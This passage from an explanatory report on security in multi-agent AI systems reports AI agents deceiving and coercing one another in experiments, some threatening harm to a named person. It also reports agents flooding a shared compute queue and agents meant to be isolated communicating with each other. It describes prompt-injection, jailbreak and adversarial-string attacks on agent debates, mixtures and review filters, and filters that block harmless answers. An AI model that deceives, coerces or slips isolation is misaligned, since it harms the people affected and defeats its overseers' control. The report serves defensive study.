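A stricter approach is to prevent outside text from becoming an instruction. In a design called CaMeL, an agent makes its plan from trusted instructions alone, and the material it later reads can't change that plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested this design in systems with several agents. When each agent had its own separate CaMeL protection, a few attacks still succeeded. In each, one agent read a web page containing an injection and put some of that text into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole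 request as trusted. When the system also kept instructions and data in separate channels between agents, no attack succeeded, but some harmless tasks failed because agents could no longer adjust their plans to what they read.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do if it is fooled. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a team of agents repaired faulty programs while an attacker hid instructions in the test output. One agent could run the tests and read the output but could not change the program, which was left to another agent. The agent that read the hidden instructions therefore could not carry them out. The team finished 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 for a team without restrictions. Giving all the agents the same set of permissions was much less effective. The attack still succeeded in 33 of 75 runs because the shared set had to include everything that any agent needed.

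Splitting the job gives the defender an advantage because the agent that reads untrusted text no longer needs the power to make changes. The purchasing company could have one agent read suppliers' emails and another approve payments, with only a supplier number, an amount and a due date passing between them. This would keep a persuasive paragraph in an email from reaching the second agent. A false amount could still get through, so that agent would have to check it against the order.

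The same separation matters for approvals. Suppose three of five agents must approve a payment, only one reads outside email, and the email has a 5% chance of fooling it. If the five never communicate, the attacker can get only one vote. If the fooled agent has a 31% chance of persuading each of the other four, it will persuade at least two 37% of the time. The attacker's overall chance is then 1.8%, about fifteen times the 0.12% calculated earlier for five independent agents who all read the email. If containment cuts the 31% to 1.2%, the attacker's chance falls to about 0.004%.

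A company can rely on such figures only if it has checked that its agents are separate. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another in July 2026.

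## Voting, debate and mixtures of agents

Agents that never communicate can't pass an attack to one another, but they also can't correct one another's mistakes. When several agents have to produce one answer, the designer must decide how much of the others' work each one sees. In a majority vote they see none of it. In a debate they read one another's answers, and in a mixture of agents another model reads the answers and writes the final one.

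### Majority vote

In a majority vote, several instances answer the same question independently, and ordinary software returns the most common answer. An attacker who takes control of one instance gains one vote and no influence over the others. The question is a better target because every instance reads it.

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on mathematics problems that contained stray punctuation or typing errors. Six small open models each sampled between 1 and 25 answers per problem. Voting made them more accurate, but most of the gain came from the first five answers and little came after ten. The models did worse on the altered problems than on the clean ones, however many answers they sampled. Typing errors of the kind people make did the most damage. An attacker could probably do more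 damage, since these errors did not steer the models towards any particular wrong answer.

Extra votes remove only the random part of a model's errors, so they don't close the gap. A vote selects the answer the copies give most often, so if the input makes a wrong answer the most common one, more votes make the group more reliably wrong.

An average success rate can hide this. Suppose that 95 of every 100 fraudulent emails are weak and fool a copy 1% of the time, while the other five are strong and fool it 81% of the time. A single agent pays 5% of the invoices. A committee of 25 copies also pays about 5%, because it rejects the weak emails but accepts nearly all of the strong ones. An attacker who can practise on a copy will send only strong emails.

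Copies also behave alike when many different choices would be reasonable. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running the same model started a shared programming project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their line of work the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited computing queue flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run Claude.

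### Debate in rounds

In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads other agents' answers and reasons and revises its own. After a set number of rounds, a vote or a judging agent decides the final answer. An agent with the right answer can correct the others during these rounds, but an attacker who controls one agent can also use it to try to persuade the others.

Agents can change their answers even without hearing a good argument. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes research in which agents adopted the popular view without being told to, and two follow-up studies suggest that they can adopt wrong answers in the same way. A stubborn agent can also persuade others. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three different models debated what was wrong with plants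 in photographs. Grok 4.20 was one of the less accurate models and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet its reasoning led Qwen-VL to change its verdict 324 times. None of these models was trying to mislead the others, but an attacker could instruct a captured agent never to change its answer.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put one deliberately misleading agent into debates. The agent used confident, coherent arguments, unlike many attacks, which use odd strings of text. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. Techniques that normally improve answers, such as choosing the best of several drafts or looking up documents, could make the false arguments more convincing.

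Some attackers will have no agent inside the group and will know only which model one member runs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, which they call M-Spoiler, in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* Groups of small open models judged whether a request was harmful, and the researchers added a string of text to harmful requests to make the group agree they were safe. They tuned the string in simulated debates between the known model and a copy of it instructed to disagree stubbornly. Against a pair of Qwen2 and Llama 3, text tuned in simulated debates succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 73% for text tuned on Qwen2 alone.

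The table shows how the success rate changed as the researchers added copies of Llama 3 to the group. A pair had to agree, while larger groups decided by majority.

| Agents in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 51 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 97% | 65% | 55% | 35% | 22% | 14% | 11% | 9% |

Larger groups resisted attacks better, but the model known to the attacker also made up a smaller share of them. When Liu and colleagues used a different mix of models and kept that share at one third, increasing the group from 3 to 15 agents raised the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 72.5%. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a company gains little by enlarging a group if the attacker knows the model behind many of the new agents.

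Warnings can help agents resist a misleading adviser, at least if the warnings are specific. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, asked a leader agent to calculate the pressure loss in a pipe with the help of an adviser that insisted on a wrong formula. The leader ran GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without a warning, it accepted the wrong formula every time. When its instructions described the adviser as misleading, it rejected the formula 47% of the time. The rate rose to as much as 87% when the researchers also dropped an instruction to be concise. They suggest that a leader that writes longer responses is more likely to solve the problem itself first and so notice the error.

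A real defender seldom knows which member to warn the others about. When the warning called the adviser merely "imprecise", the rejection rate was only about 30%. This may partly explain why Kraidia and colleagues found that simple warnings did not solve the problem in their debates.

### A mixture of agents

In a mixture of agents, a language model called the aggregator combines the members' answers and makes the final decision. Unlike software that counts votes, the aggregator can be persuaded, so an attacker doesn't need to win over most of the members if one of them can convince it.

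*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a mixture with seven members in three layers. Three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write their own, and an aggregator turns the second set into a final answer. On a test of general questions, a judging model preferred the mixture's answers to those of a version of GPT-4 49.2% of the time, after correcting for length. The aggregator's model scored 38.1% by itself. When the researchers instructed one powerful model in the second layer to deceive, the mixture's score fell to 37.9%, so one dishonest member removed the whole benefit of combining seven.

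They also tested mixtures on multiple-choice questions about a long passage that the aggregator couldn't see. The honest members knew the right answers and argued for them without stating them. The dishonest member argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. When every member except the aggregator had the whole passage, one dishonest member reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. When each had only part of it, honest members couldn't contradict lies about the parts they hadn't read, and accuracy fell in the worst case from 92.8% to 44.3%. The drops aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different aggregators, but Wolf and colleagues found that dividing the passage generally made the mixture more vulnerable.

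An attacker who controls several members would also care which layer they are in. Accuracy was 23.2% with three liars in the first layer and 64.2% with three in the second. Honest members of the second layer passed on the first-layer liars' claims, whereas second-layer liars read honest answers before writing their own, which made them less convincing. When the researchers kept the honest answers from them, being close to the aggregator became an advantage for them.

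A more capable aggregator gives only partial protection. On the reading questions, with one liar and the whole passage available, accuracy rose from 71.8% with a small aggregator to 91.8% with a very large one. On the general questions, one liar did about the same damage whatever the aggregator's size. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a similar design, in which one agent weighs its peers' views and decides for the group. That agent's accuracy fell when it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments.

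### Doubting liars without ignoring dissenters

Wolf and colleagues tested several ways to protect the aggregator that don't require knowing which member is dishonest. One of the best compares the meanings of the answers, sorts them into two groups and discards the smaller group before the aggregator reads any of them. This raised worst-case accuracy on the reading questions from 44% to 82% and restored the full benefit of the mixture on the general questions.

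This filter works only if the honest members are in the majority and give similar answers. It would also discard an honest member that is the only one to know something important. Even without a filter, groups often miss what such a member knows. Anthropic tested groups whose members each held some of the facts. Groups of most of the company's models usually chose the worse option, because members either didn't mention their decisive facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree.

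The company found the opposite error, too little suspicion of a source, in its experiment with a listener and four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or more sceptical in general would reduce one error and increase the other.

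The listener could in principle identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted honest ones. Groups that can check claims against other evidence therefore don't have to trust whichever side is larger. If one purchasing agent objects that a supplier's bank account changed yesterday, the others should look up the account rather than outvote the agent or simply believe it.

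### Agents that review an answer

Agents can also work together as a filter that only decides whether an answer is safe to release. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its agents read a chatbot's answer but not the user's message, so the wording of a jailbreak never reaches them directly. In the version with three agents, one works out the purpose of the answer, another guesses what the user asked, and a third judges whether the answer is safe.

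Without a filter, the jailbreak succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 55.7% of attempts. A single reviewing agent running the small model Llama 2 13B lowered this to 9.4%, and three agents lowered it to 8.0%. A single agent therefore achieved nearly all of the reduction. Results with other reviewing models varied a good deal. The table gives the percentages of jailbreak attempts that succeeded and of harmless answers that the filter blocked.

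| Reviewing model | Attacks succeeding: one agent | Three agents | Harmless answers blocked: one agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 14.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Zeng and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers. With seven of them, moving from one agent to three reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so the main effect was to make the filter stricter or more lenient. Only two models made fewer errors of both kinds. This is partly to be expected, because the three agents divide up the analysis and only the last one can block an answer, so the system still has only one chance to refuse.

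Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 as both chatbot and reviewer. They used the original jailbreak and two others, BetterDAN and JB. The table shows the error rates as percentages.

| Jailbreak | Harmful answers missed: one agent | Two | Three | Harmless answers blocked: one agent | Two | Three |
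|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 19 | 22 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| BetterDAN | 4 | 25 | 27 | 73 | 9 | 1 |
| JB | 3 | 38 | 65 | 63 | 23 | 11 |

Every added agent made the filter more lenient. In the paper's tables, a "false negative" is a harmless answer that the filter blocked, although the abstract presents the fall in false negatives as better resistance to jailbreaks. The single agent was the most secure of the three designs against every jailbreak.

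It was also far too strict in two of the three tests. The harmless answers were all replies to failed jailbreaks, though, so the figures don't show how often it would block answers to ordinary customers. Zeng and colleagues did use ordinary requests, and their single GPT-3.5 reviewer blocked 4.4% of the answers.

The JB jailbreak produces a refusal followed by a second answer that complies, and the reviewing teams often took the refusal as a sign that the whole text was safe. Wit and Pang suggest that agents miss the overall picture when they divide the analysis, much as specialist teams miss that a task is harmful. Some of the apparent errors are debatable, however, because GPT-4.1 labelled the answers and classed a plain list of programming languages used for malware as harmful.

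Reviewing also takes time. In the original tests, a check took 2.8 seconds with one agent and 7.0 seconds with three, while Wit and Pang report about two seconds per interaction. If a company wants extra reviewers to catch more attacks, it should let each read the whole answer and block it independently. This would cause more false alarms, since a single reviewer's mistake would block a harmless answer.

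### Quorums and captured members

A company can require a quorum, meaning that a set number of members must agree to an action. This is a middle option between letting any member block an action and letting any member approve it. A quorum can also be used to determine whether agents debate. *MediHive* describes medical agents that debate a case only if less than a set share of them, for example 80%, initially give the same answer. This saves effort when the answer is obvious. But if the agents are copies of one model, a misleading case description may lead 80% of them to the same wrong answer, and they would then skip the debate that could have exposed the error.

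The right quorum depends on how many agents an attacker might capture. Suppose an attacker captures f of n purchasing agents, and ordinary payment software counts the approvals. The quorum must be larger than f, or the captured agents could approve a payment by themselves. It must also be no larger than n − f, the number of honest agents, or the captured agents could block every payment. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1. With one captured agent, three agents in total and a quorum of two are enough.

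A group without a trusted vote counter needs more members. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it can behave in any way, including telling different members different things. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group exchanging unsigned messages can tolerate f Byzantine members only if it has at least 3f + 1 members in total.

An example with three agents shows why 2f + 1 is too few. Agent A wants to pay an invoice, agent B wants to refuse, and an attacker controls agent C. C tells A that it votes to pay and tells B that it votes to refuse. A counts two votes for paying and B counts two for refusing, so A sends the money while B cancels the order. If A and B compare the votes they received, B reports that C voted to refuse, but A can't tell whether B or C is lying.

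The number 3f + 1 also follows from an argument about overlapping quorums:

- The captured agents may never reply, so the group must be able to act on n − f votes.
- Any two sets of n − f voters have at least n − 2f members in common.
- If all the members in common are captured, they can vote one way in one set and the other way in the other, and the group may make two contradictory decisions.
- To prevent this, the overlap must contain at least one honest agent, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which means that n must be at least 3f + 1.

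A group therefore needs four agents and a quorum of three to tolerate one captured agent, and seven agents and a quorum of five to tolerate two. Signing messages makes lying harder, because A and B could show each other C's contradictory votes. But if messages can be delayed indefinitely, the group still needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f captured ones. A company can avoid the problem by letting its payment software count the votes, as long as the attacker can't tamper with that software.

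Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest members reach the same decision, but the decision can still be wrong. If the same fraudulent email convinces all the honest members, they will agree to pay. The guarantee fails if the attacker captures more than f members, which is much more likely when the members are copies of one model.

If each agent has a 5% chance of capture and captures are independent, an attacker captures at least two of four agents 1.4% of the time and at least three of seven agents 0.4% of the time. If the agents instead share one outcome half the time (c = 0.5 in the earlier model), these figures rise to 3.2% and 2.7%, so the three extra agents add very little protection.

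### What real diversity costs

Using different models makes shared failures less likely, but a company can't easily tell in advance how much less. In M-Spoiler's tests on pairs of agents, the attacker always knew that one member was Qwen2. The attack succeeded 99% of the time when the other member was also Qwen2, 97% when it was Llama 3, 58% when it was Llama 2, 20% when it was Mistral and 8% when it was Vicuna. Even a model's family is a poor guide, since Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama 2 and their results were far apart. The company would have to attack each combination itself and repeat the tests whenever a model changed.

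A mixed committee also needs separate upkeep for each model, and some of its members will be weaker than others. In a quorum vote without discussion, a weak member affects only its own vote, but in a debate its arguments may also change the votes of stronger members.

Giving the agents different evidence can be a cheaper way to diversify them. The purchasing company could have one agent read the supplier's email, another compare the invoice with the order and delivery records, and a third compare the bank account with earlier payments. All three could run the same model, because a persuasive email would reach only one of them. The attacker would also have to falsify the company's own records to get all three approvals.

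But if only one agent sees each kind of evidence, no other agent can contradict it when it lies, as in the mixtures with a divided passage. By the quorum arithmetic, three agents should check each decisive fact directly, so that if one is captured, the two honest reports can outvote the false one. This triples the amount of checking, so the company might reserve it for facts that determine where large payments go, such as a supplier's new bank account.

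## Threats and bargaining: one target or many

Checking the facts can expose a lie, but a threat may be true. If a supplier really will stop shipments unless the company pays a disputed invoice, the purchasing agent can confirm this and still not know whether to pay. It has to weigh the consequences of refusing against those of giving in, and the supplier will have tried to predict its decision before making the threat.

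### Threats between two agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another. In three of their settings, one agent needed another's approval for a plan to handle personal data, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a draft research report. The reviewing agent had grounds to reject every submission. The researchers told the submitting agent whether to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or expose a named person to financial and reputational harm. The reviewer saw the consequences in system alerts, so it had reason to take threats seriously.

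In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The table combines results from six attacking models and three target models. "Where instructed" covers every run, while "where attempted" covers only those in which the agent used its assigned method and broke no other instructions.

| Method | Rise in approvals where attempted (percentage points) | Rise in approvals where instructed (percentage points) | Meetings at the attacker's preferred time | Talks ending in no deal |
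|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 36 | 31 | 70% | 13% |
| Persuasion | 18 | 19 | 36% | 35% |
| Coercion | 15 | 6 | 54% | 45% |

The two figures for coercion differ largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce anyone in 95% of its runs. Even the 15-point figure probably overstates the effect, because an attacking agent could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. The runs with real attempts at coercion may also have differed from the others in ways that affected approval. A statistical method that allows for such differences gives about 10 points, or about 6 after a further correction.

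It isn't clear that the threats themselves won many approvals. Attackers nearly always argued their case as well, and 42% of the coercion runs contained a false claim. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened a reviewer, yet it won approval as often (18% of the time) as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98% of its runs. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. If the reviewers approved because of the arguments, they don't meet the last condition of Nozick's definition, so they weren't coerced. But Smith and colleagues also suggest that an argument lets a reviewer give in to a threat without appearing to back down.

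Reviewers that refused after a threat were more explicit. They identified the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time, even when refusing put the named person at risk. The same reviewers were much easier to deceive than to coerce, so a model's resistance to threats is a poor predictor of its resistance to lies.

In the scheduling talks, the attacking agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs without pressure. Threats raised this to 54%, but 45% of the talks with threats ended with no meeting at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of these failed talks. When a target offered a compromise, the attacker tended to hold out for more, which left both users worse off. The 45% is an upper limit, because talks with threats had a limit of eight turns, compared with twelve for the other methods.

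All these tests paired one attacker with one target, so they can't show whether a group stands up to threats better than its members would alone. The best guide to that question is economic theory, which deals mostly with companies, unions and governments.

### When extortion pays

Suppose an attacker threatens n members of a group, each of which decides for itself, and a share s of them pay the demand d. If the campaign costs K, the attacker's profit is

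n × s × d − K

Suppose an attacker demands $100,000 from each of a group's 100 members, in a campaign that costs $200,000. If 5% pay, the attacker collects $500,000 and makes a profit of $300,000, although 95 members refuse. If only 1% pay, the attacker collects $100,000 and loses $100,000. The campaign breaks even when the share of members who pay is s = K / (n × d), where K is the campaign's cost, n is the number of members and d is the demand on each. Here that share is 2%, so the attack is still profitable if 97% of members refuse.

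Larger groups need to be even firmer. If a campaign against 1,000 members also costs $200,000, it breaks even when just two of them pay. But costs usually rise with the number of targets, which limits how low the break-even share can go. If the attacker spends $100,000 on preparation and $1,000 on each member, the break-even share is 2% for 100 members and 1.1% for 1,000, and it never falls below 1%. Making each member more expensive to reach raises this minimum, while automation lowers it.

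If the 100 members merge, one decision-maker faces a single demand for $10 million. If it has a 5% chance of paying, the attacker still collects $500,000 on average, and the break-even probability is still 2%. Merging therefore reduces the attacker's average profit only if the merged body is less likely to pay than the average member was.

The attacker's risk does change. The attacker has a 95% chance of losing the whole $200,000 against the single body, but less than a 4% chance of losing any money against 100 independent members, because that happens only if fewer than two pay. A small gang that can't afford many failures would prefer to target the 100 members, while a rich attacker who can try many times would care mainly about the average return.

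### Why members pay when they would be better off refusing together

Refusal is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. Suppose that 95 of the 100 members have good backups and lose only $20,000 each by refusing. The other five would each lose $500,000, so they pay the $100,000. The campaign costs the group $2.4 million in all.

If four of those five refused, the attacker would collect only $100,000 and have no financial reason to return. Refusing would cost the group an extra $1.6 million but spare it a second campaign costing $2.4 million. But a member that refuses alone loses an extra $400,000, and the attacker still makes a $200,000 profit. Even a member whose refusal was certain to prevent the next campaign would save itself only another $100,000 payment. Each of the five therefore pays, and all 100 can expect another attack.

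Economists call a member of a group pivotal if its choice changes the outcome for the group. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one party making deals with many others and finds that, given some randomness, members stop being pivotal as the group becomes very large. This makes refusal harder to sustain in large groups, unless the members can share the losses from refusing or ban payment.

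Twenty agents with one owner have less of a problem, because the owner bears every loss and can set one rule for all of them. But the agents need instructions that reflect the owner's overall interest. If the owner tells each agent only to keep its own factory supplied, an agent may pay a supplier's false invoice to protect that factory, even though the payment encourages the supplier to threaten the other nineteen.

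### Commitment

A target can discourage threats by making itself unable to give in, or by ensuring that it would lose more by giving in than by refusing. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates this with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet gains nothing by holding out for that price. An agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months is in the same strong position.

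Schelling wrote that protection against extortion depends on refusing to negotiate, being unavailable or being unable to negotiate. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff because they can't open it under threat. Trade negotiators who have authority only over cheese and cars can't make concessions in response to a threat about another tariff. A purchasing agent that can pay only invoices matching a recorded order has nothing to offer a supplier who threatens it over a disputed invoice. Schelling also noted that assigning watchmen in random pairs protects them from threats as well as bribes. A company running many instances could do the same by choosing at random which ones approve each payment.

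A commitment works only if the attacker learns of it before making the threat. If the supplier has already bound itself to stop shipments when it discovers that the agent can't pay, both sides lose. Commitments can also shift the pressure to someone else. The seller in Schelling's example could go to the person who holds the bet and offer a small sum to cancel it. If a manager can override the payment rule, a supplier who knows this will threaten the manager.

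### Reputation

A target that expects more threats has a reason to refuse the current one, even when giving in would do it less harm. Schelling observed that a union dealing with many employers can stake its reputation on one negotiation, because a concession there would weaken it in the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union can't do this convincingly. An extortionist who threatens 100 separate members has the union's advantage, because if one member refuses and goes unpunished, the others will stop believing the threats. Each member is in the employer's position, with only its own case to consider.

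Game theorists found it surprisingly hard to explain why reputation should matter. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, describes a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open. The store can fight a new rival with a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. Intuitively, it should fight the early rivals to deter the rest.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why strict logic leads to the opposite conclusion. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't deter the last rival, and the store shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens. By this logic, a company that will face 20 blackmailers should pay all of them. Selten called the result a paradox because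 he did not expect even well-informed players to behave this way.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure whether the store is a tough type that prefers fighting to sharing a market. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early rivals too, because each time it fights when an ordinary store might have shared, the rivals think it more likely to be tough. If it shares even one market, they know it is ordinary.

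Suppose a rival breaks even on entering if the chance of a fight is b, and let n be the number of towns left, including the rival's own. The rival stays away if it thinks the chance that the store is tough is above bⁿ. If b is 50% and rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store is tough, the first 17 of 20 stay away, because 10% is above 0.5⁴ (6.25%) but below 0.5³ (12.5%). Even a 1% chance keeps the first 14 away. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) analysed similar reputation effects in a companion article that describes how real firms operate in more detail.

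In this model, reputation depends on one body making all the decisions and on later challengers seeing what it decided earlier. If 100 separate members each expect only one threat in their lifetime, each is in the position of the store in its last town, with no later challengers to deter. A merged body can build a reputation, but may lose it with its first concession. Attackers have reputations too. When Kreps and Wilson made both sides uncertain about each other, the store and a persistent rival could both keep fighting, each hoping the other would give up first.

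### Divide-and-conquer offers

An attacker can also exploit each member's fear of being the only one to refuse. Suppose three members face an attacker who can concentrate on whoever refuses. If all three refuse, each loses $30,000. If only two refuse, those two lose $60,000 each. A member that refuses alone loses $120,000.

The attacker demands $25,000 from A, $55,000 from B and $115,000 from C. A pays regardless of what the others do, because refusing would cost it at least $30,000. B knows that A will pay and that refusing would therefore cost B at least $60,000, so it pays too. C expects to be the only one refusing if it holds out, so it pays to avoid losing $120,000. The attacker collects $195,000, although the three members would have lost only $90,000 in total if they had all refused.

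Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* analyses offers of this kind for a broad class of contracts. The best scheme ranks the agents and gives each an offer it will accept if it expects those ranked before it to accept. In the example, the scheme depends on demanding different sums from different members. If the attacker had to demand the same sum from everyone, the most it could be sure of collecting would be just under $90,000.

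Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied stopping the party that makes the offers from giving different agents different terms, or from steering agents towards the outcome it prefers. When agents are more willing to deal if others do, both restrictions reduce the total amount of dealing. Nobody can impose such rules on an extortionist, but the owner of several agents can require them to refer every demand to one place, where someone will notice if the demands differ.

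Whether a group can be divided also depends on what its members know about one another. B pays only because it knows about A's low price. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone sees them, but not when offers are private and an agent that receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others received. Agents that can read one another's messages could therefore be easier to divide, unless they also have a common rule for responding to threats.

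### One decision-maker with everything at stake

A single decision-maker would compare $195,000 with $90,000 and refuse. But having a single decision-maker also gives the attacker one place to apply pressure and a much larger loss to threaten. In the earlier example of 100 members, five of whom lack backups, the members paid $500,000 when they decided separately. If they merge, refusing would cost the merged body $4.4 million (five losses of $500,000 and 95 of $20,000). If it has made no commitment and doesn't worry about later threats, it will pay $4 million to avoid that loss. The attacker no longer needs to find out which members lack backups, because one payment covers them all.

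Merging can also make the losses larger. If the members move their files to a shared system, one attack may stop all their work, and the 95 that had their own backups may no longer have them. An AI system has the same weakness if one orchestrator holds every password and approves every payment.

### Copies of one model as a single policy

Copies of one model can hold separate budgets and still follow one policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. If training has made the model refuse threats firmly, every copy will refuse. A developer could announce this, and attackers could check it by testing a copy. An attacker who makes 150 test threats without a single payment can be about 95% sure that the model pays less than 2% of the time, the rate below which the campaign in the earlier example loses money. Few human organisations can give attackers such good evidence that threats will fail.

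But the same tests let an attacker search for a threat that works, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did when it practised its tricks on a simulated vending agent. Suppose each new idea costs $1,000 to test. A threat that makes half of 100 copies pay $100,000 each brings in $5 million, so testing is worthwhile if each idea has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of working. If the 100 members ran unrelated models, a threat that worked on one of them half the time would bring in only $50,000 on average, and each idea would need at least a 1 in 50 chance.

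The paired tests by Smith and colleagues give limited reassurance on this point, because each attacker had at most four messages per review to find a threat that worked. A model that dismisses those threats might still give in to one that an attacker refined over thousands of private attempts.

### Should an agent refuse once the threat has arrived?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would keep to a policy of refusing when paying has become cheaper. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend refusal with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it became public. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself. She predicts the victim's behaviour perfectly and starts the program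 only if she expects payment.

Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. Once the letter arrives, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1 million, so the agent pays. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program.

Under functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result, given everything else that depends on the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators, which must give the same answer to the same sum. If the agent's procedure refuses to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and never starts the program. The agent therefore refuses, and so rarely receives a blackmail letter. The same reasoning applies to copies of one model, since they would all do the same thing in a given situation.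 Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, similarly argue that an agent should choose a whole policy instead of deciding each act separately.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes mispredicts. If she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Above an error rate of 0.1%, refusing costs more and an agent following functional decision theory would pay, so the theory doesn't imply refusing every threat. A policy of refusing also doesn't prevent threats from an attacker who sends the same demand to all 100 members without predicting their responses.

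In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the argument. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that no similar situation will ever arise again. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, because the blackmail has already happened and it no longer matters that people who refuse are less likely to face it. He also points out another way to build an agent that deters blackmail, which is to give it enough pride, or a vengeful streak, so that it prefers ruin to giving in. Refusing would then be rational for it even under causal decision theory.

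*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating such theories as accounts of commitment. That is probably the most useful way to apply them to AI systems, because a developer chooses a model's policy before any particular threat arrives. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, though he doubts that functional decision theory would always do best. Both sides can therefore agree that training a model to refuse threats may be worthwhile. They still disagree about whether a copy that could avoid ruin by paying $1 would be rational to follow that training. In practice, a copy that reconsiders and pays gives attackers a reason to threaten the others.

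### Instances as hostages

An attacker who controls some instances might threaten to delete or corrupt them unless another instance complies. How well this works depends on what would be lost. Deleting one copy leaves the model's weights intact on the company's servers, so the company can start another. The old copy's context and unfinished work may be lost, but regular backups can keep that loss small.

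An attacker who captures one agent can make a more serious threat when the other agents depend on it. If twenty purchasing agents have separate budgets, those budgets limit what an attacker can threaten after capturing one of them. But if every order has to pass through the captured agent, the attacker can threaten to block them all. Splitting the work then hasn't reduced the attacker's leverage, even though each agent does less.

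Training could also make copies more or less useful as hostages. A model that strongly values keeping its other copies running gives attackers something to threaten. If all copies ignore such threats, and attackers know it, attackers gain little from taking copies hostage beyond the damage they do.

The experimental evidence is very limited. Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents, and their own closest test involved a threat to a named person. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 used a tool that raised the risk of harm to that person in 64% to 91% of their coercion runs. Reviewers that refused usually still judged the submission on its merits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13% of its refusals that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. The reviewers may have recognised that they were being tested, since the researchers did little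 to prevent this. An agent might also respond differently if the hostage were a copy of itself, or a colleague holding work it needed to finish its own job.

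## Ransomware against many organisations at once

There are few tests of threats against groups of AI agents, but criminals have been threatening large groups of companies with ransomware for years. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers then sell the key needed to read them. A gang may attack hundreds of organisations in the same week, and each usually decides for itself whether to pay, so the results show how separate decision-makers respond to real threats.

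### What the attackers threaten

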